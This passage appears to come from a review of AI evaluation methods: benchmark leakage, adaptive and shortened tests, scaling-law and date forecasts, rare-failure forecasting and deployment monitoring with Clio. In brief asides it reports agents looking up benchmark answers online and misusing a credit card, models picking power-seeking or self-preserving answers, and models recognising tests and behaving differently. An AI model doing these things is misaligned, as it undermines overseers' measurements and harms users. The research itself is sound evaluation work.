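A held-out test is the simplest protection, but developers can't use its questions, and each answer they receive about their results makes the test less independent. Dwork and colleagues give a way to estimate how quickly this happens. If developers have received *k* yes-or-no answers, the chance of a misleading result on the next model is at most 2 to the power *k* times what it would be for a model chosen in advance. Suppose a test would wrongly pass a given unsafe model one time in a million. After ten pass-or-fail answers, the chance could be as high as about one in 1,000. After twenty, the limit exceeds 100%, so it offers no protection. This is a worst case, and honest developers should do much better, but it is a good reason to limit how many answers they receive.

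A separate assurance team makes rationing easier to enforce. Chen and colleagues created a similar separation on a small scale by storing the hidden benchmark under a computer account that the agents could not read. A company needs separate staff, secure storage and a rule about what the team may tell developers. If the team describes the failed questions to help developers fix the model, it needs new questions to check the fix. The separation is most useful for release decisions and hard to justify for everyday training choices.

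Rotation, which replaces the questions at intervals, limits the damage from both leaks and overfitting but makes scores less precise. A test with 1,600 questions measures a score near 50% to within about 2.5 percentage points. If evaluators divide it into four sets of 400 and use one at a time, the margin doubles to about 5 points. Rotation also makes trends harder to follow because a new set can differ in difficulty. Even the careful copy of ImageNet was harder than the original. Evaluators can measure the change in difficulty by running a few older models on each new set, as long as they still have access to those models.

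Dynamic benchmarks keep a test difficult for longer, but someone has to write and verify new questions in every round. Because they concentrate on what recent models get wrong, they can miss easier tasks that earlier models could do but a new model may fail. Including a fixed set of ordinary questions alongside the new ones would detect these failures with little extra work. None of these remedies would stop a model from recognising a test and behaving differently, but data from deployed systems can help measure that problem.

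Many developers can reasonably use several different benchmarks during training, report only clear improvements on them, and keep a few test sets in reserve for release decisions. After using a reserve set to decide on a release, the developer can give it to the training team as a development test. This gets more value from the money spent writing the questions, though the developer still has to pay for a new set before a later release.

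## Experiments on choosing fewer test items

A reserve set of questions would last longer if each evaluation used fewer of them. Shorter tests would also be cheaper, which is the main reason researchers have tried to shorten benchmarks.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compares AI agents on tasks such as fixing software and using websites, and provides some of the best public figures on cost. Its evaluation of nine models on nine benchmarks took 21,730 attempts and cost about $40,000. The cheapest benchmark cost $13 per evaluation on average, and the most expensive, Online Mind2Web, cost more than $450. The researchers left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected that run to cost about $20,000. Costs also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with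 one scaffold cost $1,577 and GPT-5 with another cost $171, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

These figures leave out staff time. Before the group built its shared software, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week, and a shorter test doesn't reduce setup time.

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, put the median cost of one HAL run of 50 coding tasks at $163. That is little for a large developer, but the total grows because developers want to test many snapshots and scaffolds, and to repeat each run to see how much of the score is due to chance. HAL ran each combination only once.

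### Choosing the most informative question

Most attempts to shorten benchmarks borrow from item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing. An item is one question or task. The two-parameter version of the theory gives the chance that a model answers an item correctly:

> chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The item's discrimination, *a*, measures how sharply that chance rises with ability. On an item with low discrimination, strong models do only slightly better than weak ones, sometimes because the answer key is wrong. Evaluators estimate *a* and *b* from the answers of models that have already taken the full test.

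An item's Fisher information is a measure of how much its answer helps to pin down a model's ability. It equals *a*² × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. An answer that the evaluator could have predicted carries little information. In an invented example, a model has an ability of 1 and the evaluator can choose from three questions:

| Question | Discrimination | Difficulty | Chance of a correct answer | Information |
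|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.25 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 88% | 0.42 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2% | 0.07 |

Question A's difficulty matches the model's ability exactly, but B is the better choice because it discriminates more sharply. To estimate the ability with a standard error of 0.3, the evaluator would need about 27 questions like B or 158 like C. For a model with an ability of 3, the order reverses, and C has an information value of 1.00 while B has only 0.01.

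In a real test the ability is unknown, so in computerised adaptive testing the evaluator starts with a guess, asks the most informative question for that guess, updates the guess based on the answer and repeats. The next question is usually harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one.

### Savings on ordinary benchmarks

In an early success without adaptive testing, *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) showed that 100 well-chosen questions could stand in for the roughly 14,000 in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. It reported an average error below 2% in the estimated score. Every model answered the same 100 questions, which is simple but wastes some questions on models for which they are far too easy or too hard.

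In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) chose the questions separately for each model. They fitted the formula to the answers of 102 models on six benchmarks, then tested snapshots of six other models from different points in pre-training. To check that the short tests measured a real ability, they used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another benchmark of the same ability. The prediction was wrong by an average of 20.0 places with ten random questions and 10.1 with ten adaptive ones. With 500 questions, the errors were 9.1 and 8.3, so adaptive selection helped mainly when the test was very short.

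More than half of the improvement at ten questions came from the scoring. When the group kept the random questions but estimated ability with the IRT formula, the error fell from 20.0 places to 14.1. Adaptive selection accounted for the rest of the reduction. It also made scores steadier from one snapshot to the next, which helps a developer tell whether a training run is still improving the model.

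Adaptive selection also picks fewer questions with the faulty answer keys discussed earlier. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set. Adaptive selection also lets the evaluator stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. For one model, this took about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through, so a fixed number would have been too many early on or too few midway through.

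In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used a larger collection of 22 datasets and 172 models. On average, their adaptive tests needed 53% fewer questions than random tests to reach the same reliability, and up to 86% fewer. However, they measured this saving on 200 simulated test takers, which presumably answered just as the formula predicts. Real models won't match the formula as closely, so the true saving could be smaller.

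Truong and colleagues also trained a program to predict a question's difficulty from its text. Its predictions worked about as well as the usual method, which is to give the question to many models. This result may be more useful for secret tests than their first, because a question could leak each time an evaluator uses it.

Without such a shortcut, IRT needs results from many earlier models. *BayesAME* (2026) puts the number at hundreds or even thousands. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) tries to use incomplete records, in which earlier models answered different questions. A new test of dangerous capabilities may have results from only a handful of models, and some of those may be secret.

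### New models that surpass the old ones

The most serious problem for these methods is that they learn from earlier models. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with full results from at least 84 models on each. Every method had to estimate a model's score on the full benchmark from 50 of its answers.

The group first divided the models at random, so that the "new" models resembled the old ones. It then made the test harder by letting the methods learn only from the weakest half of the models and estimate the scores of the top 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for four of the methods:

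| Method | New models similar to old ones | New models stronger than old ones |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| GP-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression method picks 50 questions at random and uses the old models' results to learn how answers on those questions relate to the full score. It beat most of the methods that choose questions carefully, as long as the new models were similar to the old ones. Its error more than quadrupled when the new models were stronger. GP-IRT, the combined method from *tinyBenchmarks*, lost its advantage over random sampling in that case, but its accuracy did not collapse.

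A short test chosen using earlier models' results can underestimate a new model. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and no earlier model can answer 300 of them. A selection method leaves out those 300 because they don't help tell the earlier models apart. A new model then answers 90% of the other 700 questions and 80% of the hard 300, for a true score of 87%. It scores about 90% on the short test, but a formula fitted to earlier models converts this to 63%, because every earlier model failed the hard questions. A random sample of 50 questions would include about 15 of the hard ones, and its average would usually be within about 5 points of the true score.

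This error is in the worst direction for a test of dangerous capabilities, because the evaluator underestimates the model that has improved most. In the Frontier Model Forum's sequence, a model that beats all its predecessors may need further testing, so evaluators should be reluctant at that point to use a shortcut that relies on those predecessors.

AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) is the exception that Zhang and colleagues recommend. It predicts the new model's answer to every question from the old models' answers, then uses the new model's real answers to 50 questions to correct for errors in the predictions. If the predictions are poor, the method does about as well as a random sample. It beat random sampling on 18 of the 19 benchmarks even for stronger models, but the gain was modest. Its error was 12.6% lower than that of random sampling with 50 questions and 2.3% lower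 with 200.

Zhang and colleagues also claim that random sampling beats every other method if it gets twice as many questions, even when the models are similar. Their averages for similar models don't quite support this. The error was 3.3 points with 100 random questions, compared with 2.7 for the best method with 50. With 200 random questions it was 2.1, compared with 2.0 for 100 chosen ones. The claim holds easily for stronger models, where the error was 3.1 points with 100 random questions and 4.0 for the best alternative with 50.

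Doubling the sample is therefore sensible when questions are cheap. It is less attractive for testing agents, because Ndzomga found that a single coding task could cost as much as $32. At that price, another 50 tasks would add $1,600.

*Random Is Almost Enough* (2026) gives random sampling some more support. In one of its comparisons, random subsets had an average error of 3.9%, against 5.0% for anchor points, a method that groups similar questions and picks one from each group. The random results varied more, which matters to an evaluator who will draw only one sample.

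Zhang and colleagues' critique is open to two reasonable objections. They left a gap between the weakest half of models and the top 30%, which is a harsher test than a typical release, since a new model is usually a smaller step up from the last one. They also did not test the fully adaptive method. But Hofmann and colleagues accept much of the problem. Their method assigns the same maximum difficulty to every question that no earlier model answered correctly, and a stronger model soon reaches those questions. They recommend refitting the formula regularly with new results. That helps with the next model, but the method still measures the first model to make a big jump poorly.

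### Agents: rankings and scores

The best reply comes from work on agents, where some shortened tests preserve the ranking of agents even when the scores are wrong. Ndzomga's rule is to run a new agent only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts solved. The rule follows the IRT idea that an answer is most informative when it is hard to predict, but doesn't require fitting the formula. Across the agent benchmarks where the rule was practical, it cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%.

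Ndzomga then compared several ways of choosing tasks under more difficult conditions, including agents built on unfamiliar scaffolds. Even then, the best method put 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. Score predictions worsened much more, from explaining 90% of the variation in full scores in the easiest condition to 65% on unfamiliar scaffolds. When the methods could learn only from agents submitted earlier, the ranking still had a correlation of 0.90 with the full ranking. This test is closer to real use than a random split, although the newest results came from only a few months after the largest benchmark's launch.

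As with the ImageNet models, a correct ranking is enough to compare agents but not to apply a safety threshold. Ndzomga recommends full runs when a benchmark is introduced, when evaluators check for drift, and when capabilities improve sharply. The rule also fails when too few tasks are of medium difficulty, as in SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark that had only four such tasks.

Two other projects used past agents' results to pick a smaller set of tasks. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a 40-task set that needs 17% of the runs and ranks 24 entries in nearly the same order. Almost any balanced set of that size would have preserved the ranking about as well, but careful selection did reduce the error in the scores. *cua-speedrun* (2026) describes a check in which the researchers leave out one agent, choose tasks using the others,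 and see whether the short test gives the left-out agent the right score. This is a good check for ordinary agents, but it gives less evidence about a record-breaking one, since only one of the left-out agents can be the best.

The initial cost can also cancel the saving. If an evaluator had to pay for 100 full runs at $163 each to find out which tasks to keep, that would cost $16,300. Halving the length of later runs saves about $80 per run, so it would take about 200 runs to recover the money. Evaluators can avoid much of the initial cost by using results from public leaderboards, because someone else has already paid for those runs.

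### Safety tests

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the adaptive method to six safety benchmarks. They repeatedly held out ten models, fitted the formula to the rest, and looked for the shortest test whose ranking had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the full benchmark's ranking. On five benchmarks they found one:

| Benchmark | Full length | Adaptive test | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, random sample of same size |
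|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The adaptive method cut AIR-Bench from 5,694 questions to six, a reduction of 99.9%, but a random sample of 38 questions, a reduction of more than 99%, already reached a correlation of 0.93. Most of the reduction is possible because the benchmark is far longer than a ranking requires. On the sixth benchmark, SafetyBench, random selection did better, passing a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 questions, while the adaptive method had not reached 0.90 with 3,000. The held-out models were chosen at random, so the study doesn't address the objection about models that surpass all earlier ones.

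Ranking seems a poor goal for many safety tests. If every earlier model refuses a request, that request has almost no value for ranking them, and an adaptive test will rarely include it. Yet a new model's compliance with it may be the most important finding of the evaluation. Before choosing their fixed subsets, Spagliardi and colleagues removed questions on which nearly all models behaved the same way. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates* similarly lists as candidates for replacement 28 tasks that at least 95% of the entries passed. Of these, 26 test whether an agent resists unsafe pressure or reports misconduct.

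Shorter tests are also worse at finding rare failures. If an agent does something dangerous on one task in 200, an evaluator has a 92% chance of seeing it at least once in 500 tasks, but only a 22% chance in 50. Kapoor and colleagues went through the records of many attempts and found agents looking up a benchmark's answers online and using the wrong credit card to book flights. A smaller set of tasks could have preserved the rankings but left fewer records in which to notice such behaviour.

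*Evaluating More with Less* (2026) treats estimating an agent's success rate and finding its failures early as separate goals, and tests selection methods on each. This suits safety work better than assuming one short test can do both. A developer could run a short adaptive test on frequent training snapshots, then a fixed set of the most serious questions before release, including those that every earlier model passed.

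### Choosing between subjects

All of these savings come from choosing items within a benchmark already chosen for use. Suppose an evaluator shortens two 500-question tests, one on dangerous biology and one on privacy, to 50 questions each. IRT doesn't help decide how to spend the money saved. A biology question and a privacy question may have the same Fisher information, but Fisher information measures precision on each test's own ability scale. It doesn't include the harm from a mistake, which the value of information does.

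*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) comes closest to choosing between whole tests. It describes a method for predicting a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others, and studies across 133 benchmarks when such predictions are reliable. If a model's privacy score were highly predictable from tests it had already taken, the evaluator could skip the privacy test and lose little information. But safety may not be a single trait. Spagliardi and colleagues point out that a model can refuse direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to prompt injection. An evaluator who skipped the prompt injection test because the model had refused harmful requests could miss that vulnerability.

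## Forecasting studies: can early or cheap results show what to test later?

An evaluator who skips a test because of earlier results is making a forecast. The forecast may be that a large model will behave like a small one, that a finished model will resemble its early snapshots, or that a model with mediocre scores on general benchmarks won't have a dangerous skill. Developers rely on such forecasts when they exempt models from testing because they expect them to lag on general benchmarks, and when they track the leading indicators the Frontier Model Forum describes. Researchers have checked many of these forecasts, mostly for harmless abilities such as answering science questions or fixing software.

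### How the forecasts work

Scaling laws are formulas for how models improve as developers add computing, data or parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). They were first used to predict loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, used a simple version that goes from computing to loss and then from loss to a benchmark score:

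> loss = *E* + *A* / *C*^*α*
>
> score = *b* + *a* / (1 + e^(*k*(loss − *L*₀)))

In the first formula, *C* is the training compute, *E* is the loss that more compute can't remove, and *A* and *α* set how fast the rest shrinks. In the second, *b* is the score from guessing, *a* is the most a model can gain above *b*, *L*₀ is the loss at which it has gained half of *a*, and *k* is how steeply the score rises. The developer trains a few small models, fits both formulas to their results, and enters the compute planned for the large model.

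An invented example with a four-choice test shows why the second step is harder than the first:

| Training compute | Loss | Benchmark score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3.00 | 25% |
| 10 | 2.79 | 25% |
| 100 | 2.63 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 2.50 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 2.40 | 87% |

The loss falls steadily, but the score stays at the level of guessing and then rises sharply. A developer who has trained only the two smallest models can see the loss improving but has no rise in scores to use in fitting the second formula.

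Outsiders rarely know a model's training compute, so observational scaling laws, which Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed in 2024, use the scores of models that are already public instead. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Ruan and colleagues tabulated models' benchmark scores and looked for the combination of scores on which the models differed most. This one number explained about 80% of the variation, so they treated it as a measure of general capability and used it to predict scores on other tests. However, evaluators must run several benchmarks on a new family of models before they can predict anything about it.

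Trend extrapolation needs even less information. The evaluator plots the best models' results against their release dates and extends the line.

### Choosing training data with small models

Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models to test whether small experiments can show which training data will work better in larger models. They used 25 datasets and 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starts for each combination. In about 80% of pairs, the dataset that did better at 150 million parameters also did better at 1 billion, compared with 50% for guessing. A run at the smaller size takes about 2% of the compute of a run at the larger size.

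Eight versions of the scaling-law method did no better than this simple ranking for the same compute. That is a little surprising, because a ranking at one model size can't show that one dataset will overtake another as models grow. Such crossovers seemed common, but they were hard to tell apart from chance because results from repeat runs at the largest size had a standard deviation of up to two percentage points.

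The results varied a great deal between benchmarks. Small models could predict the winners on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with about a hundred-thousandth of the compute that other benchmarks needed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were hardly better than guesses until they came from snapshots of the billion-parameter models themselves, so a useful test of an ability like that has to come quite late. Snapshots from partway through a larger run predicted as well as finished small models that had used the same compute, so developers don't always need separate small models.

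Being wrong about one pair in five is tolerable when choosing data, since the likely result is a slightly worse model. That error rate would be poor for deciding whether to test a model for help with biological weapons. None of the models in the study was large enough to provide such help.

### Which benchmarks work at small scale

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to tell, with little compute, which benchmarks support such decisions. They define signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and noise as how much one model's score varies over its last few training snapshots. They divide both by the average score. If models score between 30% and 40%, and one model's score typically varies by one percentage point, the ratio of signal to noise is about 10.

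The ratio of the two quantities was a good guide to whether results from small models would identify the right dataset, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks, while neither quantity was a good guide alone. Developers can improve the ratio with little extra effort by averaging a model's last few scores, which raised the share of correct decisions on a 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%. They can also drop the noisiest parts of a test. Using only 16 subjects from MMLU led to slightly better decisions than using the whole benchmark.

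Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may also point to faulty questions, but their evidence is weak. Ten of the 20 MMLU subjects with the most errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios, but since MMLU has 57 subjects, chance alone would produce an overlap of about seven.

The biggest improvement came from replacing the ordinary score, which records whether the model got the answer right, with bits per byte. Bits per byte measures how much probability the model gave to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length, so it can improve before the model gets anything right. The change raised the share of correct decisions from 68.3% to 95.3% on MBPP, a programming test, and from 51% to 90% on Minerva MATH, a mathematics test.

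In mathematics, the small models predicted which large models would give more probability to correct solutions, but not necessarily which would solve more problems. This is because Heineman and colleagues count a decision as correct if small and large models rank the datasets the same way on the same score. Magnusson and colleagues tested whether small models' probabilities also predict large models' accuracy. On two programming tests, the probabilities did so about 80% of the time. On two mathematics tests, they did little better than guessing, and passed 80% only when the researchers scored the large models by probability too. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can carry out a cyberattack needs to predict success, which the small models' probabilities barely did on the mathematics tests.

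As with questions that don't help to rank models, a low ratio is no reason to drop a safety test. A self-replication test that every current model fails has no signal, but the first time a model passed it would be important.

### Are sudden jumps real?

Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that some abilities, which they called emergent, seem to be absent in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones. If such jumps are common, a screening test on a small model might give no warning of them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps depend heavily on how researchers score the task.

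For example, suppose a task has ten steps and a model passes only if it gets every step right. If its chance of success at each step rises from 50% to 70% and then to 90%, its chance of passing rises from 0.1% to 2.8% and then to 35%. The model improves steadily at each step, but if only the whole task is scored, it seems to gain the ability all at once.

The programming results support this explanation, since a smoother score revealed progress that accuracy had hidden. The mathematics results are harder to explain this way. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) also cites later work in which some jumps remained "stubbornly emergent" under other scores. Scoring probably explains many jumps but not all.

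A sudden jump in scores can matter for safety even when the scoring method explains it. An attacker needs all ten steps to work, so the whole-task score better reflects the potential harm, while the step-by-step score is more useful as a warning. Evaluators therefore have good reason to record both, and to check how progress on single steps has translated into complete attacks by earlier models.

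### How often scores follow a smooth curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and found that scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly enough to extrapolate. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too much, or showed no trend.

Small changes in the set-up could also change the pattern. Two studies had ten tasks in common, and three of these scaled differently between the studies. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in the other. The studies differed in several details, including the number of answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend in one study, apparently because that study's models were too similar. Measuring loss on computer code instead of web pages also reversed which of two datasets looked better for a question-answering task.

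The 39% comes from one collection of tasks, and Lourie, Hu and Cho limit their conclusion to current practice. Part of the problem may be careless training of the small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried many combinations of hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that developers choose before training. They could see no scaling law with four combinations per model size, but they could see one with 64, and it was accurate with 256.

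Small models need more of this tuning. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tries four random settings therefore has about a 28% chance of a good result at the smaller size and 73% at the larger. If the smallest models are badly tuned, the fitted curve will be wrong.

Better tuning helps predict the loss, but *Small-Scale Experiments* found that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate to larger models. It recommends using small models to understand how a design behaves as it grows, and being more cautious about exact predictions. Similarly, rankings from shortened benchmarks held up better than scores.

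### Forecasts with dates

Pimpale and colleagues made forecasts specific enough to check. They fitted a straight line from release date to the ratings of the best models on Chatbot Arena, then an S-shaped curve from those ratings to scores on the benchmark they wanted to forecast. They tested the method on six general benchmarks by using earlier models' scores to predict later models' scores. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points. Replacing the ratings with a measure of general capability, similar to Ruan's, reduced the error to 8.2 points, but the ratings were available for almost all leading models. Some of the test periods were only two months long, which is weak support for a forecast nearly a year ahead.

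In February 2025, they predicted these scores for January 2026:

| Benchmark | With a simple scaffold | With the best public scaffolds |
|---|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research; experts score 1) | 0.73 | no forecast |

The two columns differ so much on software because of elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the software tasks with the researchers' simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. In the forecast, models reach 90% around March 2026 with the best scaffolds and in January 2028 with the simple one. An evaluator who tracked only the simple scaffold could therefore expect models to reach 90% almost two years too late.

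The software forecast is now hard to judge because the benchmark is faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. If skill alone can't pass those tests, a model that hasn't memorized answers can score at most about 84%, which is below the forecast of 87%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a very high score could partly reflect memorization. Pimpale and colleagues' curve assumed that a perfect model would score 100%, an error that fitting the trend more carefully would not have corrected.

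AI cybersecurity capabilities have probably advanced faster than forecast, judging by a different set of tasks that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

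In November 2025, the institute estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious because they left out the new reasoning models, which use more computation for each answer. The institute's faster trend begins with those models.

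A revision like this changes when developers should test. Suppose a developer tests every six months and wants a warning before a model can handle eight-hour attacks. The developer can set the alert threshold at about 4.8 hours if the horizon doubles every eight months, but has to set it at 3.3 hours if the horizon doubles every 4.7 months. A developer still using the November estimate could see a result of four hours, wait for the next scheduled test, and find that the model had already passed eight hours.

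AISI checked whether its February estimate depended on any single model by leaving out one model at a time, which gave doubling times of 4.1 to 5.0 months. This check only shows that the trend was consistent across the older models, and the next two models broke that trend. AISI says it is unclear whether they are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

The newest horizons are also very uncertain, because only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models solved nearly all of them. The institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens (chunks of text) per task, which keeps results comparable but understates what the models can do. Without the limit, success rates are so high that the institute can't calculate a horizon.

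A later snapshot of Mythos Preview did better than the one the institute tested first. It completed both of the institute's simulated network attacks, including one that no model had finished before. Evaluators who test only when a new model is released would miss an improvement like this.

### Forecasting rare failures

A developer may also need to know how often a finished model will do something rare. Kaur's calculation showed that 520 clean prompts say almost nothing about a failure that occurs once in 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, learn more from clean prompts by measuring how close each one came to producing a failure:

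1. Collect a sample of queries, such as 1,000 attempts to get instructions for making a dangerous chemical.
2. For each query, estimate *p*, the chance that the model's answer contains the harmful content. This is possible even if the model refused when the evaluator first asked.
3. Convert each *p* to −log(−log *p*) and keep the ten highest values.
4. Fit a straight line between those values and the logarithm of how many queries it takes to find one that high.
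5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

In an invented example, the most dangerous of 100 queries gets a harmful answer one time in a million, and the most dangerous of 1,000 does so one time in 10,000. The line then predicts that the most dangerous of 10,000 queries would get a harmful answer about one time in 460, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about one time in 60. Small chances also add up across queries. If users send a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets a harmful answer.

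Jones and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's Claude models with queries about 19 chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both overall figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so average absolute errors stayed below two percentage points.

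The method understated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the queries. But a developer relying on a single forecast would still get false reassurance about one time in three. A more realistic trial counted an answer as a success if it contained a key piece of information about the substance. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether at least one query would succeed more than half the time.

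The method can also forecast propensities. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts (instructions that set up a model for a particular job) and measured how likely each was to make the model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points when no prompt in the sample had made the bad answer more likely than not, which is when a developer would most want a forecast. The questions were multiple-choice, so the results don't show what a model would do when it can act.

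One experiment used forecasts to choose whether a red team should next spend its budget on many attacks written by a cheap model or on fewer attacks written by a better one. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, against 54% for always choosing the option that won more often overall. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79% of the time. The gain is modest when the options are close, but a wrong choice then makes little difference.

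The experiments extrapolated to at most 1,000 times as many queries as were tested, while a popular model may handle billions of queries a day. The test queries and the later queries also came from the same source. In deployment, later queries can differ from those tested because attackers change their methods when one fails and customers find new uses for a product. Deployment simulation, which replays real users' conversations, starts from more realistic queries but can't include uses that don't exist yet.

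### What a screening test can decide

Forecasts of this quality are good enough to justify running a test earlier, since a false alarm only means testing sooner than necessary. A developer can also use them to choose between datasets or divide a red-teaming budget, as long as it can tolerate being wrong fairly often.

A developer may not need to repeat every test on a redesigned raw model if it only matches the loss of one that evaluators have already tested. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, even when nobody could have predicted those capabilities. Lourie, Hu and Cho caution that the link between loss and ability is "far from absolute". A matching loss also does not show what post-training or a better scaffold might add, so the finished system still needs its own tests.

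Like shortened benchmarks, forecasts are a weak reason to skip a test when the new model surpasses all the earlier ones. A date forecast also extrapolates beyond existing models, so a cautious evaluator would plan around the early end of its range. Pimpale and colleagues' best guess was that models would reach 90% on Cybench in December 2026, but their 95% range began in April 2026, so a harder test should have been ready by then. For expert-level AI research, the range ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to set a date, so the only sensible plan is to test regularly.

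Screening tests are likely to miss most often on skills where every earlier model scored near zero, and on the first models that developers train or equip in a new way. New dangerous capabilities are likely to appear in the same cases, so a screening test's record on past models will probably overstate how well it works on the next one.

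## Data from deployed systems

The forecasts in the previous section started from benchmark scores or from prompts that evaluators wrote. Once a model is in use, its developer also has the requests that real people choose to send, and can use them to decide what to test on the next model. The evidence comes from four main sources:

| Source | What developers can learn | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
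| Usage analysis | Common uses, including ones nobody planned for | Rare uses, and what people do with the answers |
| User reports | Failures that annoy or hurt users | Errors that users don't notice |
| Misuse monitoring | Known kinds of abuse | Abuse that looks like ordinary use |
| Incident databases | Failures that someone made public | Unreported failures, and how often any failure occurs |

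### Usage analysis and misuse monitoring

Anthropic built Clio to find patterns across millions of conversations with Claude without staff having to read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps:

1. A language model notes a few facts about each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Clio groups conversations with similar topics.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each group.
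4. Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad categories down to thousands of narrow ones.
5. Analysts explore the groups on a map, which they can colour by, for example, how often the model refused.

Clio put 94% of almost 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics in the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, much less than most of the tests discussed so far.

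Clio is most useful for choosing tests when its results differ from those of another safety measure. Tamkin and colleagues asked a Claude model to rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for groups of conversations where the ratings differed from the results of Anthropic's classifiers, which are programs that flag harmful conversations. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material, and they wrongly flagged requests for help with a CV or with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Each of these errors could become a test for the next version of the classifiers. But the researchers treated the model's ratings as correct, so this method won't find a harm that both the model and the classifiers miss.

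Anthropic also used Clio to find a network of accounts that generated keywords for search-engine spam. No single conversation broke the rules, so a test that grades one conversation at a time could not have caught it.

In ordinary runs, Clio protects privacy by discarding small groups of conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives fewer than 50 as an example cut-off. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches this filter off and restricts who can read the results. Tamkin and colleagues warn that even then, Clio only finds patterns across many conversations, so it is no use for spotting a single case of extreme misuse.

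Usage data already shape some tests. In a test of Claude Mythos Preview's task preferences, groups of real uses informed 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks, according to the *Clio* entry in a third-party guide to the model's system card.

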